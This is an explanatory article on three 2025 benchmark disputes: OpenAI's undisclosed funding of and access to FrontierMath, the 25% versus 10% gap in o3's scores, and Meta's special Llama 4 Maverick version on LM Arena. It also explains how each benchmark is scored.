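# TechCrunch's reporting on benchmark disclosure disputes over OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

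## The three stories and how the scores behind them are made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a fixed procedure, for scoring and comparing AI models. Between January and April 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch reported three disputes over benchmark scores. Two involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one involved Meta, the owner of Facebook. Each concerned facts that a company or a tester had disclosed late, only in part, or in small print.

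On 19 January TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and that Epoch AI, the research institute that developed it, had not disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *OpenAI’s involvement in math test development raises questions about AI benchmarking*, credits TechCrunch and a forum post by the user Meemi.

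On 6 April TechCrunch reported that the version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick that took second place on LM Arena differed from the one developers could download. LM Arena is a site that ranks models by users' votes. Kylie Robison of The Verge credited TechCrunch with the first report, in a passage that *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* reproduces.

On 20 April TechCrunch reported that Epoch AI had run its own test of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, while OpenAI had announced more than 25%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, covered the same gap two days later and cited TechCrunch for the scores of rival models, most of which were around 2%.

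TechCrunch, founded in 2005, covers technology and start-up companies. Its reporter Kyle Wiggers wrote the Maverick story, according to Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*. Wiggers joined the site in March 2022 and became its AI editor in March 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He left that June for a communications job (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*). The account of the three articles below relies on other outlets' reports of them and on the primary documents.

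### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath consists of several hundred problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* groups them by difficulty into tiers, which range from undergraduate to research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days.

Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test question and its solution, the model may answer correctly from memory. Older benchmarks are badly exposed to this problem. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that MATH, a popular mathematics benchmark, came from contest problems available online,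 and that another benchmark, MMLU, drew on practice questions for graduate and medical exams.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how a run currently works. The model receives one problem and the type of answer required, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. It may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function, named answer(), that takes no inputs and returns the result. A program then runs the function and checks the result. The score is the share of problems answered correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

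Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right number through a shaky argument gets full credit, and one that does nine-tenths of a hard problem correctly but gives the wrong answer gets nothing. This makes the test easy for Epoch AI to score and leaves no room for a grader's personal judgment.

This kind of checker can score a model wrongly if a problem or its answer on file contains an error. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of them and removed 12, which left 338 problems in the benchmark. Both disputed o3 scores come from the problems before these corrections, so neither measures o3's ability very exactly.

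The same model may also score differently on the same problems if any part of its scaffold changes. The scaffold is the instructions and software around the model, which set its prompts, tools, limits and number of attempts. Epoch AI's current scaffold allows one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem and forces the model to submit once it has used 660,000. Each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds, and no variables carry over from one piece to the next.

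### How LM Arena works

LM Arena has no answer key. Researchers at Berkeley and other universities started it in the spring of 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. By April 2025 it had collected more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site.

A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The ranking excludes votes from users who already knew the names when they voted, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The founders also filtered out conversations that mention a model's name or its maker, according to *Chatbot Arena*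 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the Elo system, which LM Arena used at first, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A's expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Take a lead of 100 points. Then 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so the leader should win about 64% of the votes between the two. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

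Chess players improve and decline, so the classic Elo method adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. Most AI models stay fixed after release, so in December 2023 Arena moved to a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a constant strength and finds the strengths that best fit the entire record of votes. To produce the Arena score, the site multiplies each strength by 400 and adds 1,000, which brings the numbers into the familiar range of chess ratings. Arena calls this step purely cosmetic. The scores are relative, so adding 50 points to every model would not change the predicted result of any matchup.

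Small gaps between Arena scores mean little. Bansal and Maini found public discussion of leads of 5 to 20 points, which by the formula above correspond to winning between 50.7% and 52.9% of votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site lists a model once its rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and ignoring ties, chance alone can move a rating by about 20 points in either direction.

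The votes measure people's preferences after a brief encounter. Birchtree compares the site to the Pepsi challenge, in which people who took a single sip tended to pick the sweeter drink. The founders had evidence that the votes also track quality, because Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgments. Both can be true, since a correct answer can also gain votes by being chatty.

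### Who relies on the scores

Developers use scores to decide what to build as well as to advertise it. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained" and which models get released. This is the company's own account of its influence, but outsiders took a similar view. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought that "billions of dollars of investment" now depended on evaluations from LM Arena, though he gave no calculation for the figure. The Decoder, a news site, wrote during the FrontierMath dispute that benchmark results play a crucial role in attracting attention and investment, although they can be hard to translate into real-world performance.

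Buyers want to know only how well a product will work at the price and speed on offer. They can't learn that from the score of a special version, or from a run that used far more computation than a customer would ever pay for. Buchmann (2025) made this complaint about Maverick in *Meta caught whitewashing AI benchmarks*, arguing that scores lose their meaning when developers enter optimised versions that nobody can obtain. Crouse drew a milder lesson from the o3 case, which was to look into the version numbers.

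People who forecast AI progress plot benchmark scores over time, and FrontierMath appealed to them because it was new, hard and private. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's mission as helping the AI community and the public to understand and measure what AI can do. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2%, while o3 scored a little over 25%, a rise of more than twelvefold. If some of that rise came from a more generous set-up, the forecasters' curve mixes progress in models with changes in how people test them.

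Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board), told Fortune that OpenAI had deliberately structured its o3 presentation to make the company look closer to that goal than it was. Meyer's article offers no evidence about OpenAI's intentions beyond Marcus's word, but forecasters face the same difficulty whether or not the presentation was meant to mislead.

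### What a reader needs to know about a score

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what ties the tester has to the developer, under what conditions the test was run, and which model was tested.

Benchmark makers commonly have ties to the AI companies whose models they test, partly because good tests are expensive to make and AI companies have the money and the interest to fund them. OpenAI commissioned most of FrontierMath and could see most of its solutions. LM Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and it shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site. Bansal and Maini propose that testers publish a statement of their financial incentives, much as financial firms have to manage conflicts of interest between their divisions.

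They also tried to measure how a tie could bias a result even when everyone acts in good faith. Two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the staff of two companies that supply training data and also judge models. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set. Both judges then compared the two copies on 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time. Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time, favouring the one trained on Claude's answers. The researchers report a bias for each judge, but both figures come from the same 93-vote difference between the judges, so the experiment cannot show which judge was biased, or whether both were. It does show that the choice of judge can decide the winner. That danger applies to tests in which a person or model judges quality. On FrontierMath,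 where a program checks the answer, a tie would have to affect the result in some other way, such as through early access to the problems.

The test conditions are the scaffold, the selection of problems, and the test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10% for o3 came from different conditions, and neither set is the correct one. A generous run shows researchers what a model can reach at the limit, and a modest run shows customers what to expect, provided that each score is labeled with its conditions.

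A product name is often not enough to identify a model. LM Arena had this problem in 2023, after pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which means the March version would win about 57% of votes against the June one. LM Arena considered other explanations, such as a change in who was voting, and put the March version back online to collect new votes. Its performance still held up after 1,000 of them. Meta's case was starker, because Maverick earned its second place with a version that Meta had not released. A model's identity and test conditions can also change together, as when OpenAI's December score was for a prerelease o3 and Epoch AI's April score was for the o3 on sale.

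Failing to disclose any of these facts is a different fault from contamination. A company could disclose its funding, its scaffold and its exact model version and still have a contaminated score. This can happen by accident, since training data gathered from the web often contains the questions of common benchmarks, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. A company could also hide its funding of a benchmark and have a clean score. Both charges arose in April 2025, when Meta was accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark material. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, denied this outright, but Meta did not deny that it had entered a chat-optimised version of Maverick on LM Arena.

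Publishing a number that no test produced would be even more serious, but the record of the three disputes contains no evidence of it. LM Arena's users voted for Meta's experimental version, and LM Arena, not Meta, computed the score. OpenAI's 25% was self-reported, meaning that OpenAI measured and published the score for its own model, so outsiders had to take it partly on trust. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed in January 2025 that OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have.

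## Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper on FrontierMath, which was released on 7 November 2024, did not name a funder. The fifth version, on 20 December, thanked OpenAI in a footnote "for their support in creating the benchmark". OpenAI announced o3 the same day and used the model's FrontierMath score of 25.2% in its marketing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The footnote did not mention money, or that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

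### How the story came out

Much of the rest came out in January 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who work on AI safety. The user Meemi, whom Meyer describes as an Epoch AI contractor, complained there that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, meaning to check a model's progress during development. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the material. Epoch AI had issued a formal clarification by 24 January, according to a dated summary by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum.

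The main facts were already on LessWrong when TechCrunch reported the story on 19 January. Meyer's Fortune article two days later traced the story to LessWrong and did not mention TechCrunch's report. The Decoder did not mention the report either. The DeepLearning.AI item credits TechCrunch, but not for any fact missing from LessWrong, so TechCrunch's main contribution was probably a wider audience.

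### What OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed

Epoch AI approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied both money and technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received all the problem statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was to withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

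Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. In his forum reply, Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material to train models.

The holdout arrangement later changed slightly. By the time Epoch AI published *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a 2025 report on a Google model, OpenAI had the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems, which left 53 held out. OpenAI had also commissioned a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems. It had the statements and solutions for 30 of these, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. Those 20 are better protected than the original holdout set, because a company that has a problem but not its solution can still pay a mathematician to solve it.

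### Where Epoch AI's statements conflict

Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had not disclosed who funded FrontierMath or that OpenAI had access to the data because the contract barred it from doing so. A few days later, Epoch AI wrote that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The two statements are consistent if the contract kept only OpenAI's name secret. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he said that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without saying which one. Such a contract would explain why contributors did not hear the name "OpenAI", but not why many of them never heard that there was an industry sponsor. It also would not explain why Epoch AI, according to the complaint that bruce summarises, still did not write to its contributors in the weeks after 20 December, when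 it was free to name OpenAI. Epoch AI's clarification does not settle whether the contract allowed it to warn contributors that the sponsor would see their solutions.

The statements about the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu described it as a set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which implied that it already existed. Elliot Glazer then wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it. According to the formal clarification, Epoch AI was "finalizing" the 50 problems, as Glazer had indicated, and OpenAI was to receive the questions, which contradicted Besiroglu's description of the set as unseen.

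So the safeguard that Besiroglu cited did not yet exist when OpenAI published its score in December 2024. His version spread anyway. On 26 January, after the clarification, the AI researcher Jason Rute was still defending Epoch AI by saying that it had a set of problems OpenAI had never seen, in Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean.

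### Whether contributors could give informed consent

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. Epoch AI paid them roughly $300 to $1,000 for each contribution, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a forum essay. The mathematicians signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to the post that The Decoder cites. That belief was natural, because people who promise to keep a question confidential tend to assume that the companies being tested don't have it.

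The essay argues that a number of contributors worried about the dangers of advanced AI and might have refused to help a leading developer measure, and so improve, its models. One contributor replied that anyone "reading between the lines" could tell from the start that the sponsor came from industry, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. But the same person had drafted an email withdrawing from the project, and decided only later that staying had been right. If guessing the sponsor nearly led one contributor to leave, being told outright could well have led several to do so.

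Joseph Myers, another participant in the Lean discussion, explained that mathematicians took the secrecy badly because papers in their field normally acknowledge their funders, and anyone can look up research grants in public databases.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a different complaint. He had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". After o3's result, he felt tricked and called the affair a publicity stunt. Rute thought he was right to feel tricked about the benchmark's difficulty, because about a quarter of the problems turned out to be at student olympiad or undergraduate level. OpenAI did not reveal how many of o3's correct answers came from that easiest quarter.

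Epoch AI conceded the objection about consent. Besiroglu wrote that the organization should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians. The objection does not depend on whether o3's score was sound.

### Whether OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems

The verbal agreement covered training, but developers can also use a test to guide their research. They try many changes to a model and keep those that raise its scores. A hard, well-made test that they can run whenever they like helps them choose, even if none of its problems enter the training data. One reader of *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* wrote that a private benchmark would be fine if Epoch AI ran it only on new releases, but that one OpenAI could run at will might help it build better systems faster.

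The essay suggests a more specific use. Some reasoning systems rely on a second model to judge each step of an argument, and developers need difficult problems with full solutions to test how well it does this. The essay raises this as a possibility and does not allege that OpenAI did it.

Two harms are possible here. Some contributors may have assisted real progress against their wishes, and the score may be inflated. A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the inflation could be. Suppose researchers test ten equally good versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of 300 problems on average. If luck affects each version independently, the highest score will be about 29%, so choosing that version overstates the model's ability by four points. Many rounds of such choices could add more, but the effect of a single round is far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

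OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". In the passages that bruce quotes, McAleese said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and that it looked at o3's results only after it had picked the version to announce. If both claims are true, o3 was not trained on the problems or selected for its performance on them. OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after the FrontierMath paper appeared, which gives his account some support. But OpenAI may have received problems before the paper appeared, and Epoch AI did not say in its clarification when it handed them over.

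Rute asked why people who had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train on public tests should suddenly distrust OpenAI over this one. Myers answered that AI companies had a poor record of collecting training data, so suspicion was natural. He preferred tests whose problems are used only once and never reach the people building the models.

Glazer said he trusted OpenAI's score because the company had no incentive to lie about its internal results, a remark the economist Paul Romer quotes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. But a company raising money has an obvious incentive to report high scores. A better reason to trust the score was that outsiders would soon be able to test o3 for themselves.

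### What the holdout problems have shown

If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on problems whose solutions the company has than on the rest. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 unpublished Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 held-out problems, which the company had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in these results. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had shown the same pattern, as five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

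The results for GPT-5.4 Pro, in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, are the most complete:

| Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but this is limited reassurance. The lower tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The data therefore fit anything from a small disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. The Tier 4 difference is in the opposite direction, probably because the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier. A better check would compare OpenAI's lead over a rival's model on the problems OpenAI has with its lead on the held-out problems.

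None of these figures is for o3. Epoch AI ran its own test of the released model in April 2025 but appears never to have published a separate holdout score for it. In its report on the Google model, Epoch AI noted that it had not observed significant differences between the two groups of problems for OpenAI's models, but it gave no figures for this comparison and did not list the models. The check that Glazer made a condition of Epoch AI's endorsement therefore appears to have no public result.

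### Whether OpenAI had an advantage over its rivals

Most other developers could see only the twelve public sample problems. OpenAI could run nearly the whole benchmark in private, as often as it liked, and decide when to publish the results. A rival that wanted a score had to go through Epoch AI. Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose how much of a competitive advantage this access had given it, including whether it had used the problems to generate new training material.

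FrontierMath stood out because it was both OpenAI's private test and the public benchmark for OpenAI's competitors. Having a good private test is not unusual. Google had two of its own for mathematics, according to Rute.

OpenAI's access to the benchmark did not give it a decisive advantage, at least later on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set records in 2025 without such access, scoring 29% on the lower tiers and 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro then took the Tier 4 record by a single problem, a margin that Epoch AI called statistically insignificant. These results can't show how much access helped OpenAI in December 2024, when it was the only company with a high score to announce.

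Defenders of the arrangement point to the cost of the benchmark, which explains why Epoch AI took OpenAI's money but not the secrecy, or why no other company could buy the same access. At $300 to $1,000 each, 300 problems would come to between $90,000 and $300,000 in authors' fees alone, before anyone had checked them or built the software, and AI companies were willing to pay.

### What Epoch AI discloses now

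In its clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements without waiting to be asked. Its results pages now carry a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI has also disclosed payments for tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for the evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and committed to publishing the results regardless of performance. It then published a Tier 4 score of 2% for Grok 4, with a warning that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. Google commissioned the Deep Think report, in which Epoch AI noted the payment and described the model's invented citations and its wrong answer to a grade-school word problem.

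Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists the organization's larger clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI appears three times, for the development of FrontierMath, an audit of its data in 2026, and access to a newer benchmark. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for commercial contracts, and Epoch AI may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

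The newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains mathematical questions that nobody had solved when Epoch AI selected them, so there are no solutions to leak. The valuable part is the verifiers, the programs that check proposed answers. In *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot version, Epoch AI committed to selling access to the verifiers on uniform terms and to giving no company exclusive rights. A grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot, and Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark. As of July 2026, only OpenAI had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

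## Why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, its head of research, said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings". The quotation comes from Coconote's transcript of the event, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Press reports have "test-time compute settings", which is clearer.

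On OpenAI's chart, the bar for o3's 25.2% had a darker lower part and a lighter upper part, and neither Chen nor anyone else at OpenAI explained the difference in the announcement. *o3*, a video commentary from the same night, interpreted the dark part as the score from one attempt per problem and the light part as the score when o3 answered many times and its most common answer counted. Glazer later put the lower score at 10% or less and wrote that Epoch AI did not know what the higher one meant.

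OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. Two smaller OpenAI models, the older o3-mini and the new o4-mini, did better in the same test, according to Crouse. The o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%.

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores had already differed for o3-mini. When OpenAI (2025) released that model in January, it announced a provisional result of over 32% of FrontierMath problems solved on the first attempt with access to Python. Epoch AI got 11%. Glazer, who had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run, described them as extremely long. In them, the model held a dialogue with itself, catching its own errors and backtracking until it was confident of a solution. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from o3-mini.

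Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested that the scores may have differed because OpenAI used more test-time compute, a stronger scaffold, or a different set of problems. OpenAI added that they may also have differed because it had changed the model.

### A different model

In *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Maity reports an explanation from Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Zhou said OpenAI had optimised the production version for real-world use and speed, so its results could differ from those of the December version.

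ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, had tested both the preview and the released version of o3. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and able to handle images. OpenAI also indicated that the released version did not have the test-time compute available to the preview.

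The o3 preview scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with limited computation and 88% with far more. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 did not return answers to seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted these as wrong. Seven correct answers would have raised the score to only 60%. At high effort, o3 returned 37 answers, too few for a fair score.

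Part of that drop may be specific to ARC-AGI, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but did not train the released model on them directly. For FrontierMath, OpenAI had access to most of the problems but denied using them in o3's development. The ARC-AGI results therefore confirm that OpenAI changed the model, but they can't show how much the change reduced o3's performance in mathematics.

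### More computation per problem

A tester can use more computation by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try the same problem many times and combining the answers. ARC Prize's two runs of the preview differed in the number of tries. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports six samples per puzzle for the cheaper run and 1,024 for the expensive one. The cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles and the expensive one 5.7 billion, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both. The expensive run used about 170 times as much computation and scored 12 points higher. At ARC Prize's later price estimates, the cheaper run cost $26 per puzzle and the expensive one $4,560.

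Epoch AI has measured what repeated attempts can do on FrontierMath. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and calculated pass@N, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in N attempts:

| Attempts (N) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
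| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling added less than the one before. Burnham then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them.

Pass@N gives credit for a correct answer even if the model also gave 31 wrong ones. Someone without the answer key has to choose among them, for instance by taking the most common answer. No method of choosing can score higher than pass@N, since it can't pick a correct answer that the model never gave. For GPT-5, 32 attempts could add at most 17 points. For o4-mini, which was closer to o3 in ability, 20 attempts reached 33%, or 14 to 18 points above its published scores. The gap for o3 was 15 points, so repeated attempts alone could have produced it only if OpenAI had a very good way of choosing the right answer.

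The effect of longer reasoning is harder to assess. Epoch AI's scaffold originally stopped a model after 100,000 tokens per problem, and GPT-5 scored 25% with that limit. With ten times the budget, it scored 29%, a gain of about 12 problems. But GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only about nine problems (3%), so some of the gain was probably luck, unless being told in the prompt that it had more tokens changed how GPT-5 worked.

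Epoch AI raised the limit for all models in November 2025, so its April test of o3 used the lower limit. If o3 hit that limit about as rarely as GPT-5 did, this lowered its score by a few points at most. OpenAI could also make its internal models reason for much longer than customers' settings allow, and the o3-mini traces suggest that it did. Raising Epoch AI's limit would not reproduce that effect, because a higher limit only helps a model that would otherwise be cut off.

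### A stronger scaffold

OpenAI did not describe the scaffold for its December run. Access to Python alone can't explain the o3-mini gap, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run code. OpenAI may still have used better prompts or tools, or a better way of managing long solutions.

Scaffolds can make a large difference. In a review of how testers run benchmarks, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface used to access the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

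On FrontierMath, the closest comparison is between GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Across those runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run, which Burnham attributed to web search. A single run scored 27%, slightly below GPT-5. A new tool can therefore change which problems a model solves without raising its score much.

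### Different problems

OpenAI appears to have used an early version of FrontierMath with 180 problems. A launch-day thread quoted in *o3 oh my* names that version, dated 26 November 2024, and reports the rise from 2% to 25% without mentioning compute settings. Epoch AI used 290 problems from a version dated February 2025.

o3 solved about 45 of 180 problems in OpenAI's test, for a score of 25.2%, and 29 of 290 in Epoch AI's, for a score of 10%. No whole number of solved problems out of 180 gives exactly 25.2%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or left some problems out.

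The 180 problems probably all come from the full set of 300, which consists of Epoch AI's 290 private problems and ten public ones. This is unconfirmed, since Epoch AI may have replaced some problems between versions. If they do, the most favorable case for this explanation is that the 180 included all 29 problems o3 solved in April and all ten public ones, and that o3 would have solved those ten too. Its score would then be 39 out of 180, or 21.7%, which is six problems short of 25%.

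Chance could account for the missing six. A score of 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of nearly two points, or about five problems. Results also vary between runs. When Epoch AI compared two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, each had solved six problems, but only four were the same. The best case is still very implausible, because it requires o3 to fail all 120 problems outside the older set. If o3 instead solved problems in the older set at twice the rate of the others, an overall score of 10% would mean only 12.5% on the older set. The choice of problems may have added a few points, but it does not explain the gap.

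### The most likely explanation

The best clue is the dark part of OpenAI's own bar, which shows a score of 10% or less. If both parts of the bar were for the same model and problems, OpenAI's settings alone were enough to raise o3's score to 25%. Epoch AI's result matches OpenAI's lower score, as Gülen (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The released o3 was a different model, but it was not necessarily worse at mathematics under ordinary conditions.

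Outsiders still can't tell how much of the rise came from longer reasoning, repeated attempts or the scaffold, which OpenAI could have explained in one sentence under the chart. The o3-mini traces point to longer reasoning.

### Whether OpenAI had implied 25% for the released model

Gülen and Maity both wrote that o3 scored lower than OpenAI had "initially implied". OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because Chen mentioned the aggressive settings, the chart included the lower score, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the start that the company was not launching o3 that day.

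Other parts of the presentation gave the opposite impression. Chen compared o3's score under special settings with those of products already on the market. OpenAI said it planned to launch the full o3 shortly after the end of January, under the same name. The presenters gave separate ARC-AGI scores for low and high compute, but read out only the higher score for FrontierMath. The video *o3* argued that, because a release seemed so close, OpenAI had probably not achieved the score with an amount of computing power that it could never realistically offer the public.

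"Implied" was therefore a fair word. Maity's headline, which has "promised", goes too far, because OpenAI never said what the released model would score.

### How often developers' scores differ from independent ones

A gap this large is unusual, at least on simpler tests. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found no significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The published score was furthest above Epoch AI's for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, by 2.8 points.

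Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were above Epoch AI's. On average, the developers' scores were only about one point higher, which could easily be chance. The standard error was two to three points for each model, so the comparison could reveal an exaggeration as large as o3's but not a small one.

Testers also have little room to improve a score on GPQA Diamond. The model needs no tools, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers for one model, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of that size. The result is good evidence that developers do not routinely invent or inflate scores. It is weaker evidence for benchmarks like FrontierMath, where a model can work for hours with tools and the tester makes many more decisions.

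### How the 2026 audit affects both scores

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a later human review raised the figure to 42%.

Such errors usually lower a score. For its index of overall model ability, Epoch AI now treats 43% of the old Tiers 1–3 problems as impossible to get right and rescales old scores accordingly. Those tiers correspond to the set behind both o3 scores. The same adjustment would turn OpenAI's 25.2% into about 44% and Epoch AI's 10% into about 18%. These figures are rough because they assume that errors were equally common in both sets of problems and that o3 never scored on a faulty one. The first score would still be about two and a half times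 the second, so the audit changes the estimate of o3's ability but doesn't explain the gap.

Errors in the problems also change how to interpret the GPT-5 experiment. By October 2025, all models and runs combined had solved 57% of the problems, and Burnham estimated that the models of the time would top out below 70%. Many of the problems that models seemed unable to solve were probably flawed.

The corrections raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores have since risen faster than the corrections alone could explain. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists GPT-5 at 22% and the best model at 100% on the corrected Tier 4.

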